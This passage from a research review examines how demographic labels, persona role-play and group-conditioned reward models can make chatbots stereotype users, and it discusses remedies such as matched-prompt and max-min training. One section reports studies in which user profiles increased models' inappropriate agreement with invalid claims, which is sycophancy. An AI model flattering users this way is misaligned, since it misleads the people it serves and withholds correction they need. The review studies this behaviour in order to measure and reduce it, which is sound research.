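| Offensiveness, Black people | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, White people | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |
| Politeness, Asian people | −0.027 | +0.047 | +0.029 |

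After tuning, the models exaggerated how much more offensive Black annotators found the texts, and predicted a difference for women that did not exist. Their politeness predictions moved in the wrong direction for Asian annotators. We would expect these errors from a stereotype. The review *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes similar evidence that answers from models given a demographic identity resemble outsiders' expectations of a group more than its members' views.

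The untuned models' gains are less impressive than they look because these models initially rated texts as more offensive than people did. Naming almost any group lowered the models' ratings, which brought them closer to those of people in general.

Comparing two groups removes such general shifts. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.070 higher than White annotators'. Naming the groups made the models' ratings differ by 0.075 before instruction tuning and 0.106 after. For women and men, the real difference was −0.003, while the models produced differences of +0.018 before tuning and +0.043 after. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made the models exaggerate group differences more on this task, although the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

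This doesn't make untuned models the better choice, because the tuned models were already much closer to the annotators without any group label, by 0.077 on average. Only about six people rated each text, so the real spread within a group is uncertain.

### Can more attributes make a model worse?

Language models often do worse when they are told more about a person. Someone who knew the true average for every combination of attributes could only benefit from the extra detail, since they could ignore whatever didn't matter. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available attributes on five tasks, such as rating toxicity or identifying emotions, with five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters.

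Models usually agreed most with the annotators when given one to three demographic attributes, and never when given the full set. On toxicity, Mistral 7B's agreement score (1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 when it was given sexual and gender minority status and political affiliation. Using all eight attributes significantly reduced agreement for most models. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes, and adding race alone lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score from 0.349 to 0.252.

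The gains at the peak are probably overstated. Eight attributes form 28 possible pairs but only one full set, and the best of 28 attempts will often look good by chance. But picking the best pair can't explain why a single attribute lowered some scores so much. A model that used the true group averages would not lose accuracy this way.

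## How can a stereotype become what a model is rewarded for?

If a chatbot stereotypes people because its prompt names their group, a developer can fix this by deleting the label, but training builds a stereotype into the chatbot when it is part of the reward. A stereotype can get into the reward in two ways. A reward model can learn a group's average preference from real choices, and training can turn that average into the answer almost every member gets. Or a language model can play members of the group and choose for them, so that its guesses about the group become the training data.

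### From a majority to a rule

A group-conditioned reward model gives each response one score for everyone in a group. Training then adjusts the chatbot to maximise the average score minus β times its divergence from the starting model. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes response y, and π(y) is the probability after training. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. With only two responses, A and B, the solution is simpler to write as odds:

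odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Take the group in which 60 of 100 people prefer response A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits their choices exactly gives A a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are 1.5 to the power 1/β:

| β | How often the 60 get the response they prefer | How often the other 40 do | Average for the group |
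|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 60% |

With β = 1, the chatbot reproduces the group's split, but with β = 0.1 it writes A almost every time, so the 40 people who disagree with their group almost never get the answer they prefer. The training has still worked correctly, because a lower β gives more people the answer they prefer on average, and the objective has no term for which people don't get it.

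In the second group, only 40 of 100 people prefer A. A reward model pooled across both groups would score the responses equally, so everyone would get their preferred response half the time, whatever the value of β. With group conditioning and β = 0.1, the 120 people who agree with their group's majority get their preferred response 98% of the time, and the other 80 get theirs 2% of the time. A gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' preferences becomes a gap of 97 points in the chatbot's answers. Group membership explains 4% of the variation in what people want but 93% of the variation in what they get. The chatbot hides disagreement within each group and exaggerates the difference between the groups, even though the reward model learned from accurate data.

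Training can also push a chatbot's answers beyond any that people compared. Suppose the simplicity of the starting model's answers follows a bell curve, and members of a group choose the simpler of two answers 55% of the time when the answers are one standard deviation apart. If the reward model extends this pattern in a straight line, each standard deviation of simplicity adds ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points, to the reward. Training with β = 0.1 then moves the average answer by 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 standard deviations, making it simpler than about 98% of the starting model's answers and perhaps simpler than anyone in the group wants.

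Developers sometimes set β much lower than 0.1. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used 0.001, at which the formula gives A practically every time. But the formula describes training that runs to completion, and real runs usually stop earlier. Their method also rescales the scores for each prompt, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

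#### The same risk with preference types

The same amplification happens when people are assigned the wrong preference type. In the earlier example with two types, a guess based on four choices puts 8% of type 2 people, who usually prefer long responses, in type 1. Type 1 members pick the concise response 80% of the time, so it scores ln 4 points higher for that type. With β = 0.1, the misplaced people would get the concise response almost every time.

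Unlike a demographic label, a type can change as the person makes more choices. But if the chatbot now offers this person only concise responses, their new choices will provide little evidence of the length they prefer, so a mistaken type may last.

### When a language model makes the choices

Shenfeld and colleagues needed data in which many people judge the same pair of responses, which PRISM doesn't contain. They created it with language models:

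1. They selected 2,262 controversial prompts from PRISM, each with an existing response.
2. For each prompt, they picked a participant at random, and a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rewrote the response to suit that person's profile.
3. For each of the resulting pairs, GPT-4o read the profiles of 50 participants and picked the response that each would most likely prefer.

This produced about 110,000 preferences, none of them from the people in the profiles. If GPT-4o predicts that a religious person would want a traditional answer, the prediction enters the data as that person's choice. If the prediction is wrong, held-out accuracy can't reveal the mistake, because GPT-4o also generated the held-out choices.

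Besides demographics, the profiles included people's stated values and their own instructions for a chatbot, such as a request for concise and straightforward feedback. Shenfeld and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such role-play correlated highly with human preferences. But a high correlation could arise mostly from pairs in which nearly everyone prefers the same response. And extra information about a person's values doesn't always help. In a preliminary test by Zhong and colleagues, supplementing a demographic profile with values based on survey answers raised GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate from 81% to 93%.

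Role-play is less likely to produce stereotypes when the prompt states the preferences directly. For another dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues told GPT-4o to prefer, for example, concise and informal responses, so it didn't have to guess preferences from a person's background. They used scoring patterns learned from this dataset to personalise responses for 28 volunteers, based on 15 choices from each. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time.

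#### How persona labels can misrepresent a group

A persona can hide disagreement within a group, as an example from Occhipinti and colleagues shows. They asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to rate, as a woman, a Reddit comment attacking religious men who try to tell women what to do with their bodies. The model gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Of the four women who had rated the comment, two chose that answer, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". Labels drawn from the model would therefore show near agreement among women on a comment that divided these four.

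In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) found that persona prompts produced very uniform preferences. They collected eight responses from strong models to each prompt, so that people could reasonably disagree about which was best. They then had a reward model score the responses for each of 500 written personas. For comparison, they simulated 1,000 users by mixing the scores of ten reward models in different proportions.

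| | Persona prompts | Mixed reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which one response was the favourite of most users | About 90% | About 50% |
| Prompts on which at least five responses were somebody's favourite | About 30% | About 60% |

The second row partly reflects the difference in numbers, since 1,000 users have more chances to pick an unusual favourite than 500. Zollo and colleagues also had no data on how people chose between these responses, so the comparison doesn't show which column is closer to real people. Their personas came from a single reward model, and a chatbot playing the same personas might make choices that differ more from one persona to the next.

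Uniform labels worsen the amplification because they widen the score gap before training begins. Suppose role-played members of the 60/40 group choose A 95% of the time. The reward model then scores A higher by ln 19, or 2.9 points, instead of 0.41. Even with β = 1, which would have reproduced the real split, the trained model now produces A 95% of the time.

### Does a label make a reward model represent a group?

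A developer might try to avoid collecting group data by adding a demographic label to the prompt of an existing reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested this on seven open models. Each model scored every possible answer to survey questions from OpinionQA, and Elle converted the scores into percentages. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched each demographic group's answers, using the same alignment score that researchers use for chatbots.

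Without labels, the models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same. These included people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle then named the target group in the same three ways that Santurkar and colleagues had tried on language models. The labels had very small effects, and most models matched the groups better without them.

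Elle also used StereoSet, a benchmark that gives each short context a stereotyped continuation, one that contradicts the stereotype, and an irrelevant one. After a sentence about an Arab man, the three continuations describe him as a probable terrorist, describe him as a pacifist, and mention a dog. Elle reports that demographic prompts made two of five reward models more likely to score the stereotyped text highest, made one less likely, and had little effect on the other two. The paper describes the statistical test in two different ways, so some of these results may reflect preferences the models had without the prompts.

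These results suggest that a label alone is a poor way to turn a pooled reward model into a group-conditioned one. They don't show how a model trained on labelled choices would behave. The models are also old, since Elle collected most of the data in 2024. Elle did not use any of the models to train a chatbot.

### How small differences in scores become different answers

Demir and colleagues traced how demographic words affect the reward model and then the chatbot. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or white, or as female or male. For this test, they used only requests that should get the same answer either way, such as a question about cooking. A chatbot wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept those that contained no demographic words. A recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, then scored each response twice, once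 with each prompt in the pair.

Identical responses usually scored higher under the white or male prompt:

| Prompts compared | Average advantage | For responses written to the white or male prompt | For responses written to the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Male and female | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The average advantage has no effect on training, because training compares only responses to the same prompt. But the last two columns differ, so responses also got a bonus under the prompt they were written for. Demir and colleagues estimate this bonus as half the difference, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to race or gender even when neither matters.

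A bonus this small can have a visible effect. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one scores 0.09 points higher under the white prompt and the other scores 0.09 higher under the Black prompt. If the model starts out equally likely to give either response, the formula with β = 0.1 would have it give each group the response that scores higher under that group's prompt 71% of the time.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the average of the 16 more likely. Before this stage, the researchers had fine-tuned the pretrained model only on conversations that mentioned no people, and its answers to the two prompts in a pair scored about equally well under either prompt. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, its answers scored higher overall, but under each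 group's prompt, answers written for that group now scored clearly higher than answers written for the other group, even after a program had swapped the demographic words.

Three language models scored the answers on whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone would stay the same if the person's race or gender changed, and whether the answer avoided unrequested comments about the person's group. Ordinary training lowered all four scores, and the failures included stereotypes. Training also widened the gap between groups on yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Yet on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the same model looked less biased than before training, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the problem.

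The judges' ratings were noisy, and the experiment used one small model, one reward model and two demographic comparisons. Still, it shows that developers can get group conditioning without requesting it. The reward model was meant to be general, but the demographic words in the prompt were enough to produce group conditioning.

The effect of optimizing for a score can be more dramatic in image generators. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with images of people from particular groups and repeatedly adjusted the random noise behind each image to raise its score from a reward model. The prompts didn't mention race. With two of the reward models, more than 80% of the images that originally showed Black people ended up labelled by a classifier as showing white people. These rewards were pooled, so the images converged on one group instead of on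 a separate stereotype for each.

### Comparing answers under the same prompt

Demir and colleagues' remedy rewards a chatbot for giving both groups equally good answers. For two prompts that differ only in gender, it works as follows:

1. The chatbot writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. A program swaps the gendered words in every response, so that "She can call tomorrow" becomes "He can call tomorrow", and leaves the rest unchanged.
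3. Under the female prompt, the reward model scores the responses written for the woman and the swapped responses written for the man. It then does the reverse under the male prompt.
4. Training adjusts the rewards to shrink the gap between the two average scores under each prompt.

The quantity to minimise is

½ × (gap under the female prompt)² + ½ × (gap under the male prompt)²

Training combines this with the usual goal of a high score. Suppose that, under the female prompt, responses written for the woman average 5 points and the swapped responses written for the man average 6. The reward model scored both sets with the same female prompt, so its general preference for male prompts can't explain the difference, and the man got better responses as measured by the reward model.

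Two simpler methods worked less well. One averaged each response's scores under the two prompts, but a response scoring 10 and 2 then beats one scoring 5 and 5. The other trained the chatbot to give each next word a similar probability under both prompts. This penalised harmless rewording and still let differences build up over a long answer. When asked about the role of a female change management executive, a chatbot trained this way wrote that women excel at the work because they listen better and have stronger empathy, but when asked about a male executive, it wrote that gender doesn't matter.

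Matched-prompt training got the highest scores from the judges and kept most of the improvement in general quality. Bias still grew, but more slowly, and the remaining failures were mostly unrequested comments about demographics. The word-swapping program can't change names or subtler clues to a person's group.

#### When the answer should depend on demographics

Equal treatment is the wrong goal for some requests, so Demir and colleagues sorted their 2,582 pairs of prompts into three classes:

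| Class | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The answers should match | Cooking instructions | 1,737 |
| The answers should differ | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Either is reasonable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

In a second experiment, they trained the chatbot on requests from the first two classes and on prompts that mentioned no people, but applied the matching goal only to the first class. The judges' scores for requests that needed different answers stayed close to their starting level, whereas ordinary training lowered them. Answers to the third class improved both when the judges scored them for equal treatment and when they scored them for good use of the demographic information.

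The separation was imperfect. Matched-prompt training did worse than ordinary training on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer depended on the group. The gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as much with matched-prompt training as without it.

To sort the requests, Demir and colleagues had a language model apply a policy developed with domain experts, and they acknowledge that people may dispute its decisions. If women and men do differ slightly in how they like cooking instructions, the method deliberately ignores the difference. This keeps the chatbot from guessing people's preferences from their group, but gives it no information about what any individual prefers.

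### Has anyone trained a chatbot on a group's preferences?

No study appears to have trained a chatbot on an explicitly group-conditioned reward and then measured whether it stereotypes the group's members. The claim that such training leads to stereotyping is an inference from the calculation and from experiments on other parts of the process.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing how a stereotype can become what a model is rewarded for. The researchers trained four small models separately for each of 13 American groups, such as Democrats or people with low incomes. They turned OpinionQA questions into conversations and built preference pairs from them. In each pair, the chosen response argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected response argued for another. A group split 60/40 therefore looks unanimous in the training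 data. They write that a model trained this way carries the group's "plurality and not its range".

They tested the models on new questions where the groups' most common answers differed. Direct preference optimisation raised the share of answers that matched the model's own group from 29% to 41%, while the share that matched another group fell slightly, to 28%. When they instead named the group in a prompt, 30% of answers matched that group and 28% matched another. Training therefore made the models' answers more specific to their groups than naming the group did.

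The effects also spread to other tasks. The researchers gave the models posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. The posts gave little or no clue to the writers' demographics. Models trained on Democrats' answers tended to validate the writers more than before, and models trained on Republicans' answers validated them less. But the study measured sycophancy (excessive agreement), not stereotyping. It also had no control models trained on randomly chosen groups, so it can't separate the effect of the demographic division from other properties of the data.

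*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a separate model for each demographic subgroup's ratings. The study scored the models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness, which again doesn't show whether the answers stereotyped anyone.

Training models for particular countries has produced a result we would not expect from the calculation. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn real people's survey answers into preference pairs, then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. On a different survey of cultural values, each version's error in matching its country's average was 16% to 28% smaller than the original model's. But the five versions were still much more alike than the countries are, and reproduced only about 18% of the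 real variation between countries. Another training method, which imitates the preferred responses without comparing them to rejected ones, reproduced 30%.

Group training can therefore shrink differences between groups as well as exaggerate them. The calculation assumes that training runs to completion, and it applies to choices like those the reward model learned from. Agarwal and colleagues instead measured average scores on nine cultural dimensions, using new dilemmas. A chatbot could give nearly everyone in a country the same answer to a familiar question and still have average scores too similar to those of other countries' chatbots.

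The researchers also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan whether a trained model's answer or the original model's was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Overall, they picked the trained model's answer 66% of the time. But they weren't asked which answer they preferred, so a stereotyped answer could do well even if it suited few of the people who chose it.

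## When is a group label still worth using?

Group labels are a poor guide to an individual's preferences, but developers can still use them to find out which groups a chatbot serves badly, to stop a majority from outvoting a minority, and to answer questions that have different correct answers for different people.

### A first guess about a new user

A method that infers preference types can't assign a person to one until they have made some choices. If the developer already knows the person's age or country, they can use that as a group label to personalise the first answer.

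Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, measured how much such facts help. They took seven datasets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, and predicted the choices of 100 people from each before seeing any of those people's choices. One method learned from other people's choices in the same dataset. The other used a language model's estimates of, for example, how much someone would pay to save an hour of travel. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when each method also received facts about the person:

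| Choice | Facts about the person include | Learned from other people's choices | Estimated by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, US | Age, income, usual type of beer | +7.9 | +7.6 |
| Travel in London | Age, driving licence, car ownership | +7.2 | +15.1 |
| Travel in Switzerland | Age, income, travel class | +1.8 | +6.7 |
| Credit cards | Age, gender, income | +0.4 | −3.2 |
| Electric or gasoline car, US | Age, income, car budget | +0.2 | −2.4 |
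| New car, US | Age, income, daily mileage | +0.1 | −4.2 |
| New car, China | Age, income, daily mileage | −0.4 | −1.0 |

The two largest gains came from datasets that included facts closely connected to the choice. For example, someone without a driving licence is unlikely to drive across London. The credit-card data contained only demographics, which added at most 0.4 points. With 100 people per dataset, changes of a few points may be due to chance. But the language model's guesses about individuals lowered accuracy on four datasets, so a developer who uses a label would do better to learn what it implies from real choices.

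A first guess also loses its value quickly. On three of the seven datasets, after one observed choice, starting from the language model's estimates was no more accurate than starting with no information.

Some recommender systems use group labels as a starting point. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) describes a video recommender that treats each new device like the average device in its demographic cohort. The system in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) uses a person's recorded group only to estimate which hidden preference group they belong to. It gives past data the same fixed weight for everyone, so people from groups with a lot of past data don't need to give more feedback to override the initial estimate.

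A developer can also ask the user a question. In the earlier example with two preference types, one choice was stronger evidence than the group label. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, then uses this to pick the most informative questions for each new user. Its answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning. The study was not designed to compare questions with demographic labels, but a chatbot that has to ask something would usually learn more by asking whether the user wants a short answer than by asking their age.

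### Finding out whom a chatbot serves badly

Suppose a chatbot satisfies 90% of younger users and 50% of older ones, and older people make up a fifth of its users. Its overall rate of 82% looks good. Removing age from the chatbot's input wouldn't close the gap between the groups, and evaluators couldn't see that gap without age labels in the test data.

A label can be useful in this way even if it predicts little. If a chatbot satisfied 60% of one group and 40% of another of the same size, group membership would explain only 4% of the variation in satisfaction, but the second group would still have good reason to complain. The developer needs demographic information only from a sample of users who volunteer it, and the chatbot never has to see this information.

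*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests how well models predict what Reddit communities prefer. The models were more accurate for communities with many subscribers than for small ones.

Audits become unreliable when they divide people too finely. With 100 people in a group, the margin of error on a satisfaction rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points. One dataset of chatbot safety ratings has 123 raters with 48 combinations of attributes, or fewer than three people per combination on average. An audit by age or gender can also miss people who share a taste. If a chatbot annoys everyone who likes short answers, and such people are equally common in all age groups, no age gap will appear.

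### Protecting a minority from being outvoted

With a pooled reward model, a large group's preferences can decide what everyone gets. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a chatbot trained with such a model falls short of the best one for a given group by at least a certain amount. This minimum is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences and smaller for groups that supply more of the data.

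Their remedy, max-min training, learns a separate reward model for each group and looks for the chatbot that maximises

the lowest value, over all groups, of (average score for the group − β × divergence from the starting model)

Suppose 80% of users value a long answer at 1, a medium one at 0.7 and a short one at 0, while the other 20% value the short answer at 1, the medium one at 0.7 and the long one at 0. The long answer has the highest average, 0.8, but is worth nothing to the minority. Max-min training picks the medium answer, which is worth 0.7 to everyone. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the same idea without a separate reward model. To avoid sacrificing too much average performance, one version minimises

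(1 − χ) × (average loss across groups) + χ × (loss of the worst-served group)

where a χ of 0 gives ordinary averaging and a χ of 1 considers only the worst-served group.

Both methods need to know each annotator's group but not each user's, because they produce one chatbot for everybody. They also need enough data from each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment in which most people wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before max-min training brought it close to parity with the majority. The paper's own method learns a few scoring patterns from everyone's choices and uses each group's choices only to learn how to weight those patterns. This improved its win rate against max-min training by up to 20%.

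Max-min training also has to compare scores across groups, and preference pairs don't supply a common scale. If every score for one group rose by ten points, the scores would fit that group's choices equally well, but a different group could count as worst off. So the developer has to choose a common starting point, for instance by measuring each group's improvement over the original chatbot.

The groups can be based on preferences instead of demographics. If people who like short answers make up 20% of every age group, protecting the worst-off age group doesn't help them, because most people in every age group prefer long answers. Chakraborty and colleagues learned their groups from choices, and *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also used preference clusters to show, with controlled data, that averaging disadvantages minorities. Demographic labels are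 better when the developer wants to protect a particular demographic group.

### When the attribute changes the right answer

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. In the United States, a military draft would apply to men but not to women. An employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. These answers depend on the law, not on how much gender or religion explains about people's preferences.

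In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built eight sets of 2,000 questions to test whether models recognise such differences. The correct answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. The two models that did best on existing fairness tests, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, scored close to 1 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones.

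Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse at recognising real differences. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but said that neither gender was after being told to be unbiased. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also made them distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. These models date from 2024, and four of the eight sets depend on contested value judgements, such as whether affirmative action is right, rather than on facts.

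*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that a model should treat groups alike when asked whether to recruit more of any group as sewing machine operators, where representation is fairly balanced, but may support such efforts for university teachers. The judgment about teachers depends on values as well as facts, since someone who rejects affirmative action would disagree with it whatever the facts about representation.

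The same reasoning applies to medicine, which Wang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't cover. Whether someone needs cervical screening depends partly on whether they have a cervix. Using gender as a stand-in for that fact gives the wrong answer for some transgender people. A chatbot can often avoid guessing by asking for the relevant fact or explaining what applies in each case.

Etiquette is harder, because a country's customs are relevant but a person may not want to follow them. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a cultural norm conflicted with someone's stated preference, such as wanting to start eating before the host. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. When people from five countries judged similar situations, they agreed least about those set in their own culture.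 A chatbot can therefore use a country label to decide which custom to mention, but not to decide whether the user should follow it.

### Evidence that demographic inputs improve predictions

Three recent studies report that information about groups can improve predictions. They differ in whether predictions improve for individuals, for groups, or for the average judgment of an item.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, trained a mixture-of-experts model to predict individual ratings. The model contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that selects two or three of them for each rating, based on the text and the annotator's identity and demographics. On a dataset of toxicity ratings of comments from more than 17,000 annotators, the model had a lower average error than the alternatives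 in every demographic group. It did worse on chatbot safety, where demographics were only weakly related to the ratings.

The improvement was in predictions of individual ratings, which the researchers averaged by group. But the model also learned the habits of particular annotators, and many annotators appeared in both training and testing: 85% to 92% in four of the five datasets, and 40% in the toxicity data. Some of the gain may therefore come from recognising individuals, as it did when Orlikowski and colleagues tested people with rare profiles.

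Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, separated each judgment of whether a text is offensive into three parts:

individual judgment = crowd baseline + demographic shift + personal remainder

The baseline is how people in general see the text, and the shift is how far people with a given profile differ from that. The researchers asked models to estimate both before predicting a person's judgment. They compared a version without demographics, one with the person's profile, and one that also had to reason about how the profile might matter. These are the averages for models that they prompted but didn't train:

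| Measure | No demographics | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Squared error for group averages | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Squared error for the population average | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Demographics improved predictions of group judgments and of the average judgment of each text, but not of individual judgments. The researchers attribute this to personal differences that demographics can't predict but that largely cancel out when many people's judgments are averaged. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement over the same text.

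Part of the gain may come simply from profiles making the model's predictions vary. A model given only the text will tend to predict the same yes or no for everybody, so its estimate of the share of people who find the text offensive is close to 0% or 100%. When the public is divided, even random variation in the predictions could bring that estimate closer to the true share.

The baseline estimates also improved, although the baseline should be the same for every annotator. Without profiles, the models estimated that 37% of the texts would each offend fewer than 10% of people, when only 17% did. With profiles and reasoning, the estimate fell to 26%. Descriptions of particular people seem to have made the models predict more disagreement. That is useful for predicting how the public will react to a text, but it doesn't require any knowledge of what a particular group thinks. On texts where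 a group departed from its usual tendency, the best version predicted the direction less than 4 percentage points better than chance.

CommunityBench treats a person as a combination of communities. Lin and Wei collected 12,149 test questions from 6,919 Reddit communities, including questions about which of roughly four comments a community liked best. The most accurate of 17 models was right 40% of the time. They then trained a small model on community preferences and used it to predict individuals' answers to social surveys. The trained model did better than the same model prompted with a person's demographics, and describing several of a person's identities worked better than describing one.

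This gain was for individuals, but Lin and Wei compared a model trained on community preferences with one that had no such training, so some of the gain may come from the extra Reddit data itself. Training a model on the same data with the communities shuffled would show how much comes from knowing about communities. People choose which Reddit communities to join, so membership may reveal more about their tastes than their age does.

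### What do individual profiles cost?

A profile learned from choices avoids some of these problems but creates others. The developer has to keep a record of what a person asked and which answers they liked, and that record may be more sensitive than their age or country. Gârbacea argues for personalisation but lists filter bubbles and psychological manipulation among its risks, and proposes limiting it with safety rules that apply to everyone.

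People's preferences can reveal their demographic group even after the labels are removed. Suppose two groups of equal size differ on many unrelated tastes, with 60% of one group and 40% of the other having each taste. Knowing one taste lets a developer guess a person's group correctly 60% of the time. Ten tastes raise this to 73%, and fifty to 92%. Sorensen and colleagues' method had no access to people's politics, yet one of its clusters consisted almost entirely of conservatives. A system that learns types can therefore end up treating demographic groups differently, and the developer would need labels to find out.

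A profile can also encourage flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate agreement, such as confirming a correct claim, from agreement with claims that a chatbot should challenge. In three datasets of human choices, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

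These averages don't show how much individuals differ. But if some people consistently choose flattering responses, a model that accurately learns their preference type will score flattery highly for them. A pooled model would at least balance their choices against other people's.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to draw the model into agreeing with a particular invented person. Placing that person's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the increase depended on whose profile was in the prompt. Putting a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect.

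The study shows that a profile can make a chatbot less willing to correct the person it describes, so a developer could leave the profile out when a user asks for a factual check. The profiles were written descriptions of invented people, and the study doesn't show whether a learned list of numbers has the same effect.

### Should a chatbot treat people as individuals?

Suppose a chatbot gives a 70-year-old engineer a simplified explanation because older users tend to prefer one. She could object even if the statistics are right. In *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004), the philosopher Lawrence Blum argues that stereotyping is wrong partly because it fails to see people as individuals and hides the variety within their group.

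The usual reply is that every prediction generalises. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, defends this view in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), using examples such as a compulsory retirement age for pilots. Testing each pilot instead would still rely on the generalisation that people with certain test results tend to fly less safely. A preference type also generalises, because it predicts the engineer's next choice from her earlier ones and from the choices of people who resemble her.

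Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts this point in *We Are All Different* (2011) and concludes that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. On this view, a chatbot may use the engineer's age if that is all it knows about her, but it fails to treat her as an individual if it keeps relying on her age after she has asked three technical questions.

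But evidence from a person's own choices also differs in kind from a group label. Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses a similar difference in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). If a taxi causes an accident and one company runs 60% of the taxis in town, that company is probably responsible. Yet most people would not hold it liable on that basis, because the 60% figure would be the same whichever company's taxi was involved. If a witness saw the taxi's colour, that evidence depends on which company's taxi it was. Similarly, the engineer would be 70 whatever kind of answer she liked, but she picks technical answers because she likes them.

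Benjamin Eidelson gives a further reason in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), arguing that respect for people's autonomy requires giving reasonable weight to how they have shaped their own lives and not disparaging their ability to make their own choices. The engineer's past choices are her own, and she can change the chatbot's picture of her by choosing differently, but she can't choose a different age.

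This doesn't rule out every use of a label. Developers can audit a chatbot by age, or train it in a way that protects the worst-served age group, without guessing anything about the engineer. Some first guesses based on age are also less objectionable than others. Showing her larger text until she changes the setting is a small imposition, but assuming that she can't follow a technical explanation is an insult, even if the chatbot corrects itself after her next message.
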